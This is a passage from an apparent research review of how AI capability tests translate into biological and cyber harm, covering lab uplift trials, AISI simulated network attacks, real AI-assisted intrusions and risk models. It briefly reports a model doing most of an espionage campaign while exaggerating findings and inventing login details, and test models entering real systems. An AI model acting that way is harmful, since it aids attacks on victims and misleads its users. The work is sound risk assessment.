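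Some of the computer-based uplift may also have come from finding information faster. In one of the eight sets, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Participants with AI scored 53.4%, and those without it scored 58.2%. That result is shaky, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help. But if it is right, a determined novice who found the paper without AI would have done about as well as one who used AI.

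Perhaps the most important explanation is that the models were often wrong. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked at a planning step that needed only a computer, where the models should have performed best. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those.

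Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore as high as 41%, compared with the roughly 21% that the original figures had implied. The higher number may overstate the ability of novices in general, since people who plan well may also be better at lab work. Even so, it suggests that bad advice caused some of the failures that people had blamed on poor lab technique.

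How much newer models will help novices depends on why the novices fail. Better answers could help a lot if the cause is bad advice, but will help only a little if the cause is a lack of physical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found, and they expect future trials to show more uplift.

Other SecureBio scientists doubt that a lack of laboratory skill ever gave much protection. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic techniques, which people can learn in days or weeks, from the expert judgment needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which can take years. The trial partly supports them. Specialists had expected novices to struggle with growing cells because it depends on practice, yet more than half succeeded without AI. But more than 80% of participants in both groups failed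 the other two core tasks, so the barrier was real for most beginners within the eight weeks they had.

### Should researchers be testing novices at all?

Some critics think that novices are the wrong people to study. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer, so they should benefit from a better model sooner than novices. A government that waits for novices to succeed would get its warning late. Past cases also give reason to worry about trained people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons, had members with graduate degrees, and investigators attributed the American anthrax letters of 2001 to a biodefence scientist.

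The usual reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if given the means. That would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with doctorates in biology. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same danger. This comparison is useful, but nobody knows whether willingness to kill is equally common in both groups. An expert can also be 1,500 times as likely to succeed when a novice's chance is close to zero.

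People between the two extremes may matter most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more than a novice, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that prior experience changed how much AI helped, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner, so it had little chance of detecting such an effect.

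The evidence on experts comes from written plans. In OpenAI's 2024 test, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that PhD-level biologists in a later test earned 64% of the available marks with AI and 37% with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

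There is a little more evidence from real use. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five worrying cases of biological research that Anthropic found among its users, all involving scientists. A novice's clumsy questions may never look dangerous enough to attract attention, so these cases don't show that scientists are the greater threat.

No published trial seems to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists in a physical laboratory. METR wants researchers to start designing such trials now, but warns that they will be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit and differ widely in skill, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Researchers could account for the differences in skill by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, then comparing that person's two results.

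### The missing parts of a real attack

The trial gave every participant a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build. Hong and colleagues also simplified some tasks and didn't ask anyone to combine them into a complete project. The completion rates of 5% to 7% therefore don't measure how many novices could make a weapon at home.

That is a good reason to distrust the completion rates, but it doesn't show whether the trial overstated the effect of AI. If most would-be attackers can't get access to a laboratory, help with the later steps makes little difference. But some people already have access, and AI might help others get what they need. Ho and Berg add that a trial can understate uplift because a real attacker may be more motivated and have much more time. Participants in the trial could not study the tasks outside their sessions or ask anyone for help online.

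Machines may eventually take over some of the physical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology and programming, found that leading models match or exceed human experts. In a real laboratory, an OpenAI model also wrote and ran instructions for a robot that joined pieces of DNA. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a more ambitious automated laboratory in Shanghai, where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments. But people built that laboratory, prepared its supplies and stepped in when equipment failed, and nobody has measured how much it would help a novice.

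### Trials are slower than new models

Companies released four new leading models during the eight-week trial. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, draws five lessons from it. The first is that careful trials don't fit commercial release schedules. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and launching it.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model. If a trial finds a problem, the company can tighten its safeguards. This works only if a few months of higher risk are tolerable and the release can be reversed. A company can restrict a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

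The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million at which METR puts the cost of one leading biology benchmark. Skilled staff are harder to find than money, and this trial needed four people's full attention for over a year. METR also warns against treating trials as conclusive, because participants may not yet have learned to use the models well. It still found the result informative, and says that several people lowered their estimates of current risk because of it.

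The trials companies run before release are still much smaller. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a test of whether novices could plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus better with its Beam model than with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. The test involved no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Because the test compared Beam with another AI model rather than with the internet, Beam could help novices a great deal and still show no uplift. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

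### How companies classify their models

Companies can't wait for a trial, so they have often added safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution, saying that "clearly ruling out" the relevant risks was no longer possible. Ho and Berg thought this was largely justified, even though the tests had not shown that amateurs could make a weapon. Opus 4 was later among the models in the laboratory trial. The trial gives no sign that Opus 4 made novices dangerous, but it can't show that the precaution was unnecessary because its result does not rule out a doubling of novices' success.

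OpenAI reasoned similarly in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, meaning that the model could help novices create known threats, though it said it had no definitive evidence of this. It classified GPT-5 the same way the following month.

Anthropic now uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts whose skills are the main limit on developing new weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic classified Mythos 5.1 the same way, again with some uncertainty.

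MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the September decision, called for new tests and third-party assessment. It noted that the newest automated CB-2 test it knew of dated from May. Anthropic kept Mythos 5.2 below CB-2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

The classification affects who can use a model and in what form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. Safeguards like these need to be better than those of 2025, when about 90% of the novices with AI in the study by Zhang and colleagues gave no sign of trouble getting past them. METR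 advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones can take months to develop.

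## Has the damage suggested by cyber tests appeared?

Some of the damage suggested by cyber tests has appeared. Britain's cyber agency reports a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, about five months after a model first completed a simulated attack on a company network. The FBI says similar campaigns began in October or earlier. But none of the official warnings gives a figure for the losses or shows how many of the attacks would have happened without AI.

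Cybersecurity is probably the best field for comparing test results with real-world harm. Cyberattacks happen every day, so a change in their number can show up within months, whereas biological attacks are too rare for that. Attacking a simulated network is also fairly close to what a criminal does, much closer than taking a written virology exam is to making a weapon.

### The simulated networks

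UK AISI has built a series of increasingly difficult networks for models to attack. The 32-step network described earlier is called The Last Ones, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is the newest and hardest.

| Network | Model | Reported | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
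| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | By June 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | By June 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | By June 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The figures for GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos version come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The April result comes from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which describes The Last Ones as an easier target than many real networks. Nobody was defending it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access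 to them.

Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no weak route planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) still reports that both models succeeded in every completed run without human help. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

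The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test didn't measure whether a model would escape notice or stay inside long enough to do damage. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login details, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports AISI's view that they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The test therefore reveals little about how hard breaking in would have been.

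Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in but less to search. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than this test showed.

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top level, if the model can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a general goal, or can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems. AISI says its result supports that rating for both Astra models. But the NCSC warned, as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today. The agency did think it "possible – perhaps likely" that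 the latest models could get into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its security standards.

The improvement on a test using real software and hardware was large, but much smaller than on Zero Energy, where the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the challenges rated easy, 30% of those rated medium and 39% of those rated hard. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge rated elite.

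Long simulations may exaggerate the gap between two models because one failed step can end the attack. In a chain of 20 steps, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 99% raises the chance of finishing from about 1% to 82%. A human attacker who can step in when the model gets stuck could get a lot of help from a model that always fails the test, so switching to one that passes would make less difference than the test results suggest.

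### Better scores and practical gains

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it judged the model too dangerous for general release. It gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many tests and had been released without catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence for both views.

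Epoch distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The improvement on exploits was clear. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or relied on benchmarks where both models scored near the maximum.

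The practical gain in finding flaws is much less certain. At 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had paid for as much searching.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used and heavily checked code library, is a useful comparison because it had reportedly already run several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four others that weren't real. Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably comes mostly from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. That can still be valuable because people have to check every report.

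Nearly all of this practical evidence comes from defenders. When a company finds and fixes a flaw, criminals can no longer use it against customers who install the fix, so the spike in April and May partly measures harm prevented. The spike can't show how much criminals with smaller budgets would gain from the same model.

### What happened outside the laboratory

The best-documented attack came before any model had completed The Last Ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a handful of important decisions in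 each operation. The model exaggerated its findings and sometimes made up login details, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic could read what the attackers had asked its model to do, so AI's part in this campaign is unusually clear. But the account comes from the company whose product the attackers used. Anthropic named no victims, and some security researchers complained that it gave too little technical detail for outsiders to check its account.

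For most of 2026, official statements about AI attacks were mainly forecasts. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had since issued fixes at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. By November 3, experts had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

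Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. These statements are hard to reconcile. News of the attacks may have taken weeks to reach the agency, or the earlier statement may have been about attacks that used newly discovered flaws, while the later one covered every attack involving AI. The second explanation fits the NCSC's remark that attackers were not exploiting any new weaknesses.

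The agency gave no count but described the attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were using software that was originally written for legitimate security testing and lets an AI model run hacking tools. They combined it with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were fast, persistent and easy to detect, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. That is only partly reassuring, because many organisations don't follow good practice.

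The most striking numbers are from Japan. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) reports that businesses told the privacy regulator of 830 cases of unauthorised access between October 1 and 16, compared with 303 in all of September. The total since April 1 was 2,094, so the average from April to August was about 192 a month. The daily rate for October 1 to 16 was roughly eight times the April to August rate.

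The share of this increase that came from AI is unknown. Xinhua's article doesn't mention AI, while Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says AI tools powered many of the attacks. The rise began well before October, since the monthly average from April to August was already more than 80% above the previous year's. The figures count reports rather than damage, and one report can matter far more than hundreds of others. Six incidents each exposed the data of more than 10 million people. The total of 260 million people counts many individuals more than once but leaves out breaches at financial and telecommunications firms.

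On December 5 the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world, including governments and law enforcement. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) says that attackers had automated several stages of their intrusions, up to and including data theft. Its main example is ARTEX, a security-testing tool released in July. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, and that the FBI gives no count of incidents.

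ThreatRoundup cites a count that found 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% first appeared after the code-sharing site GitHub took the tool down on October 8, which suggests that removing the popular download did little to stop the tool's spread. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure isn't a count of attackers.

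| Record | What it counts | Is AI's part established? | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | About 30 targets and a small number of successful intrusions | Yes, by Anthropic's account | No figure given |
| UK warning, November 2026 | Nothing; it describes a rise in incidents | Yes, according to the NCSC, but the share of all attacks is unknown | No figure given |
| Japanese reports, October 2026 | 830 cases of unauthorised access in 16 days | Not for the total | No sum of money; 260 million people affected since April, with repeats |
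| FBI warning, December 2026 | Nothing; it describes campaigns since at least October | Yes, from reports to the FBI and its investigations | No figure given |

Even a reliable count of AI-assisted attacks would not measure marginal risk, because some of the attackers would have broken into the same companies without AI. The NCSC says the tools these agents run offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, which suggests much of the change is in the number and speed of attacks.

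People may also blame AI for ordinary failures. In November, technology outages disrupted services across the United States, including systems at federal agencies. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, reports that officials attributed most of them to technical problems, although the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

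### What stands between capability and damage

An attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, and in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed and scale but not to change their goals fundamentally. A thief still has to turn stolen data into money, and a spy still needs someone to read it. But a low price can draw in new attackers and let existing ones try many more targets. At $168 an attempt, an attacker who succeeded once in a hundred tries would spend only $16,800 on the model per success.

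Most attackers can't buy the ability that AISI measured at that price, because the companies restrict access to it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Project Glasswing limited Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserves a more permissive version for approved security users. The quiet summer of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the April result was harmless, since most criminals had no access to the model that produced it.

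Restrictions help only until a downloadable model catches up. UK AISI found in 2025 that downloadable models were six to ten months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, and later measurements put the gap at four to six months. On that basis, the NCSC expects downloadable models to reach abilities comparable to those of the Astra models during 2027. AISI cautions that the shorter gap may not apply to sudden jumps like the one Mythos Preview made. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking abilities increasingly come from general progress in programming and autonomous work, so developers would also find it difficult to avoid the problem by leaving hacking out of a model's training.

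Defenders can use this delay to fix their software, and there are signs that they are. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month this autumn. The British government is also exploring the use of leading models to defend public services, according to its paper *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

But a patch protects only the organisations that install it, and publishing it can help attackers find the flaw in the old version. The NCSC now wants organisations to install fixes for internet-facing systems within hours. Many will struggle because they have to check that a fix won't break something their business depends on. An attacker loses little if an AI agent fails a thousand times, while a company could lose a day's income if a defensive agent shut down its payment system by mistake. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official,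 expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because autonomous defences aren't yet reliable enough.

### How good a forecast were the tests?

Real attacks have changed in the direction the tests suggested. Models became much better at attacking simulated networks in 2026, and attackers then used AI agents more. The test that most closely matches real attacks is The Last Ones, the easier network, which was weakly defended. The real attacks of the autumn also relied on familiar weaknesses. The models that accidentally entered real systems during tests last summer mostly got in by basic means, such as exposed login details. A model that can defeat only careless organisations can still do a lot of harm, because there are so many such organisations.

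The evidence on timing is mixed. If downloadable models had caught up with Mythos Preview four to six months after April, attackers would have had them between August and October, when the rise began according to official warnings. The dates fit surprisingly well, but the release of ARTEX in July could also explain them, and it isn't clear that the attackers' cheap models were as capable as Mythos Preview. Anyone who had waited for a model to complete a whole simulated attack would have been too late for the 2025 espionage campaign, because its operators only needed a model that could do most of the work and did the rest themselves. The number of steps a model completes is probably a better early warning for this kind of attack than whether it completes the whole attack.

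The tests did not forecast how much damage would occur. AISI measured part of P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, with some of the main obstacles removed. The British and American warnings suggest that N, the number of attempts, has risen, but they give no count. Neither the tests nor the warnings measure h, the average damage per success, or isolate AI's contribution to it. The rise in attacks is a good reason to take the test results seriously, but a regulator could not use it to tell whether AI had added millions or billions of dollars in losses.

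The Zero Energy result can't explain the attacks of autumn 2026 either, since AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November with its safeguards off. If the result is a good guide to real attacks, AI agents should start breaking into well-maintained networks once comparable models are cheap and easy to download. The NCSC's forecast puts that in 2027.

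## How is a test result converted into expected deaths or dollars?

Analysts convert a test result into expected deaths or dollars by estimating every step between the model's ability and the damage, then multiplying the estimates. Few of the steps have good data, so most of the numbers come from experts' judgement. The results help analysts compare dangers and find which assumptions matter, but they could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

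Analysts can't assume that harm is proportional to the test score. For example, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it does.

### SaferAI's six steps

The research organisation SaferAI has published a general method for these conversions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide it into six steps:

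1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. In cybersecurity this gives about 560 combinations, so the researchers drop the implausible ones and keep a small set that represents the rest.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack.
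3. Estimate the risk without AI, using past cases, incident reports and expert review.
4. Choose test scores as indicators. Each factor gets the benchmark whose tasks resemble it most closely.
5. Ask experts to map the scores to the factors. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had a model that could solve coding tasks up to a given difficulty.
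6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 criminal groups each attempt an attack 20 times a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50%, the success rate by 40% (from 5% to 7%) and the damage per success by 10%. The expected loss almost triples, to about $55 million a year, even though no single increase is more than 50%.

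In practice the experts give ranges, so the sixth step uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The spread of results reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss. It doesn't show how much worse than average a bad year could be, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

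The fifth step takes the most work. Experts tend to be overconfident, so the researchers ask each one for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and revise them privately. A single scenario can require 50 such estimates from each person and up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its first application, and nine agreed to take part.

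### What the method found for cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues modelled nine cyberattack scenarios, from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. They used two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, as indicators. The AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated losses in seven of the nine scenarios, and the largest increase was in phishing. In some scenarios AI mostly brought in more attackers, and in others it mostly made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

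The nine experts made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. They also ran these simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the humans. The two groups' probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. After multiplying the estimates together, the increase in risk based on the humans' estimates could be more than ten times the increase based on the simulated experts'.

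Estimated losses fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that the AI tools of the time would sometimes mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is plausible, but part of the fall comes from how they expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than those used for the risk without AI, which reduced the small chance of very large losses and so lowered the average.

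Murray and colleagues rightly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The "seven out of nine" result mostly reflects one language model's estimate of how useful language models are to criminals. The figures are also a year old. The researchers made a second set of estimates for a future model that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks, and those estimated losses were much higher still. After the progress of 2026, the second set is probably closer to the present situation.

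### A worked example: an epidemic started by one person

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the nonprofit research group GovAI, estimates the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic. Righetti publishes all his main inputs, so readers can check where the estimate comes from.

Righetti considers a future model that passes two thresholds. First, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of science graduates who can complete a demanding virology task by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. Second, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, without added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90% range for the 14,000 estimate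 is 1,200 to 305,000.

The calculation has six inputs, and Righetti estimates most of them separately for three groups of people. Where two numbers appear below, the second is his estimate with AI.

| Input | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
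| Would overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Average deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

Righetti's table labels the third row as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but elsewhere in the report he defines this input as a success rate, and the numbers fit that definition.

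Multiplying the first five rows for each group and adding the three results gives a yearly chance of about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it, close to the published figures. But multiplying these chances by 2.5 million deaths gives about 4,000 and 28,000 expected deaths a year, twice what Righetti reports.

The reason is that Righetti reports medians. In half of his model's 100,000 runs, the number of deaths was below the published figure. The 2.5 million is an average, which a few enormous epidemics pull far above the median. Righetti calls the 14,000 "expected deaths", but expected harm is an average too. He assumes that many of the inputs follow a lognormal distribution, in which most values are fairly small and a few are huge. If the results have roughly the same shape, their average is about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths a year. By this rough calculation, comparing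 the 14,000 with average deaths from another cause would make the biological risk look several times too small.

### How much of the increase comes from the test?

The trial in Righetti's first threshold would measure only one of the changes in the table, the rise from 1% to 11% among science graduates. If nothing else changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would roughly triple, from 0.16% to 0.47%, whereas he reports a sevenfold increase.

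The rest comes from Righetti's judgement about what else such a model would do. He assumes that it would double the success rate of biology PhDs, and that graduates would be twice as willing to try once they knew AI made success more likely. He makes similar changes for everyone else. These are reasonable guesses, but the trial would not test them. The second threshold doesn't change the numbers, because he assumes that the lower ability of the extra people who got past the laboratory stage would roughly cancel out AI's help with planning.

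The number of deaths assumed per epidemic also has a large effect on the estimate. In another scenario, AI or some other tool also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, to 1.3%, but expected deaths jump to 52,000 a year, mainly because Righetti raises the average epidemic's death toll from 2.5 million to 10 million.

Converting deaths to dollars adds another assumption, the dollar value of each death. Righetti uses $8.75 million, a figure based on US government guidance, which puts the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion a year. He also cites a global estimate of $3 million per death, which would put the same deaths at $36 billion a year.

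### Did other people agree?

Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 8,000 with it. These are fairly close to Righetti's estimates, but the reviewers had read a draft explaining his reasoning, so his numbers may have influenced theirs.

A separate survey of 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters gives Righetti's estimates more independent support, because the respondents had not seen them. On the most similar question, their median forecast of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.3% to about 2%. These forecasts may be higher than Righetti's partly because they include laboratory accidents.

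The medians don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. Some of the 11 gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap. The six specialists expected a much smaller effect on deaths than Righetti did. Their median rose 40%, from 5,000 to 7,000 deaths a year.

The reviewers' estimates became more uncertain with each step from the laboratory to the harm. Their typical range spanned a factor of about ten for the number of people capable of making a virus, about a hundred for the chance of an epidemic, and about a thousand for deaths. Better laboratory trials would reduce only part of this uncertainty, because they can't measure how many people want to start an epidemic or how many would die in one.

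### What the laboratory trial does to the estimate

After Righetti's report, the trial by Hong and colleagues found that AI did not significantly help novices complete the core laboratory tasks. This result falls short of his first threshold because the largest plausible gain on the trial's main measure was about 7 percentage points, compared with the 10 he specified, and the tasks were easier than the complete three-month project he had in mind. The figure of 14,000 deaths is therefore an estimate of what might happen if a future model passed the threshold, not of the danger from 2025 models.

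Putting the trial's results into Righetti's table gives a rough idea of that danger. The trial's best estimate was that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. If AI raised the chance of completing the whole project by the same factor for everyone without a biology PhD, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.18%. If the gain instead compounded over three successive tasks, success would become almost three times as likely and the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise to 0.24%.

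Both results are far below 1%, mainly because about three quarters of the risk without AI in Righetti's table comes from people with biology PhDs, whom the trial did not test. If AI already helps trained biologists a great deal, this calculation misses most of the added danger. It also doesn't apply to the models of 2026, which may help novices more.

The trial was also a test of the experts on whom all these methods depend. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare their median forecasts with what happened:

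| | Success without AI | Success with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the worst forecasts of the three groups, and the biosecurity experts ranked in the middle. With so few people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The result is still a reason for caution when using specialists' estimates in a risk model, because people who do this work every day may badly misjudge how well beginners will do it.

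The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

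Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to suppose that a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in the laboratory roughly doubled the forecast risk.

This effect is much weaker than Righetti's sevenfold increase in risk from a gain of only 10 percentage points. The gap is smaller in absolute terms, with the forecasters adding 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance and Righetti adding 0.9. His threshold also covers more of the work an attacker would have to do, and the forecasters' figure includes accidents, which may depend much less on what novices can do. In both cases the risk grows by a smaller factor than laboratory success, because a lack of laboratory skill is only one of the things that stop people from starting epidemics.

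The forecasters did not expect a fivefold gain soon. Their median forecast for novices with AI was 7% for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. They may be too cautious this time, since AI's progress on benchmarks has outpaced most forecasters' short-term expectations.

### Errors that multiplication can hide

Multiplying average success rates gives the wrong answer if the stages depend on each other. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each of five stages 90% of the time, while the other half succeed at each stage 50% of the time. The average success rate per stage is 70%, which multiplied across five stages gives an overall chance of 17%. The correct answer is 31%, because the same skilled people tend to get through all five stages.

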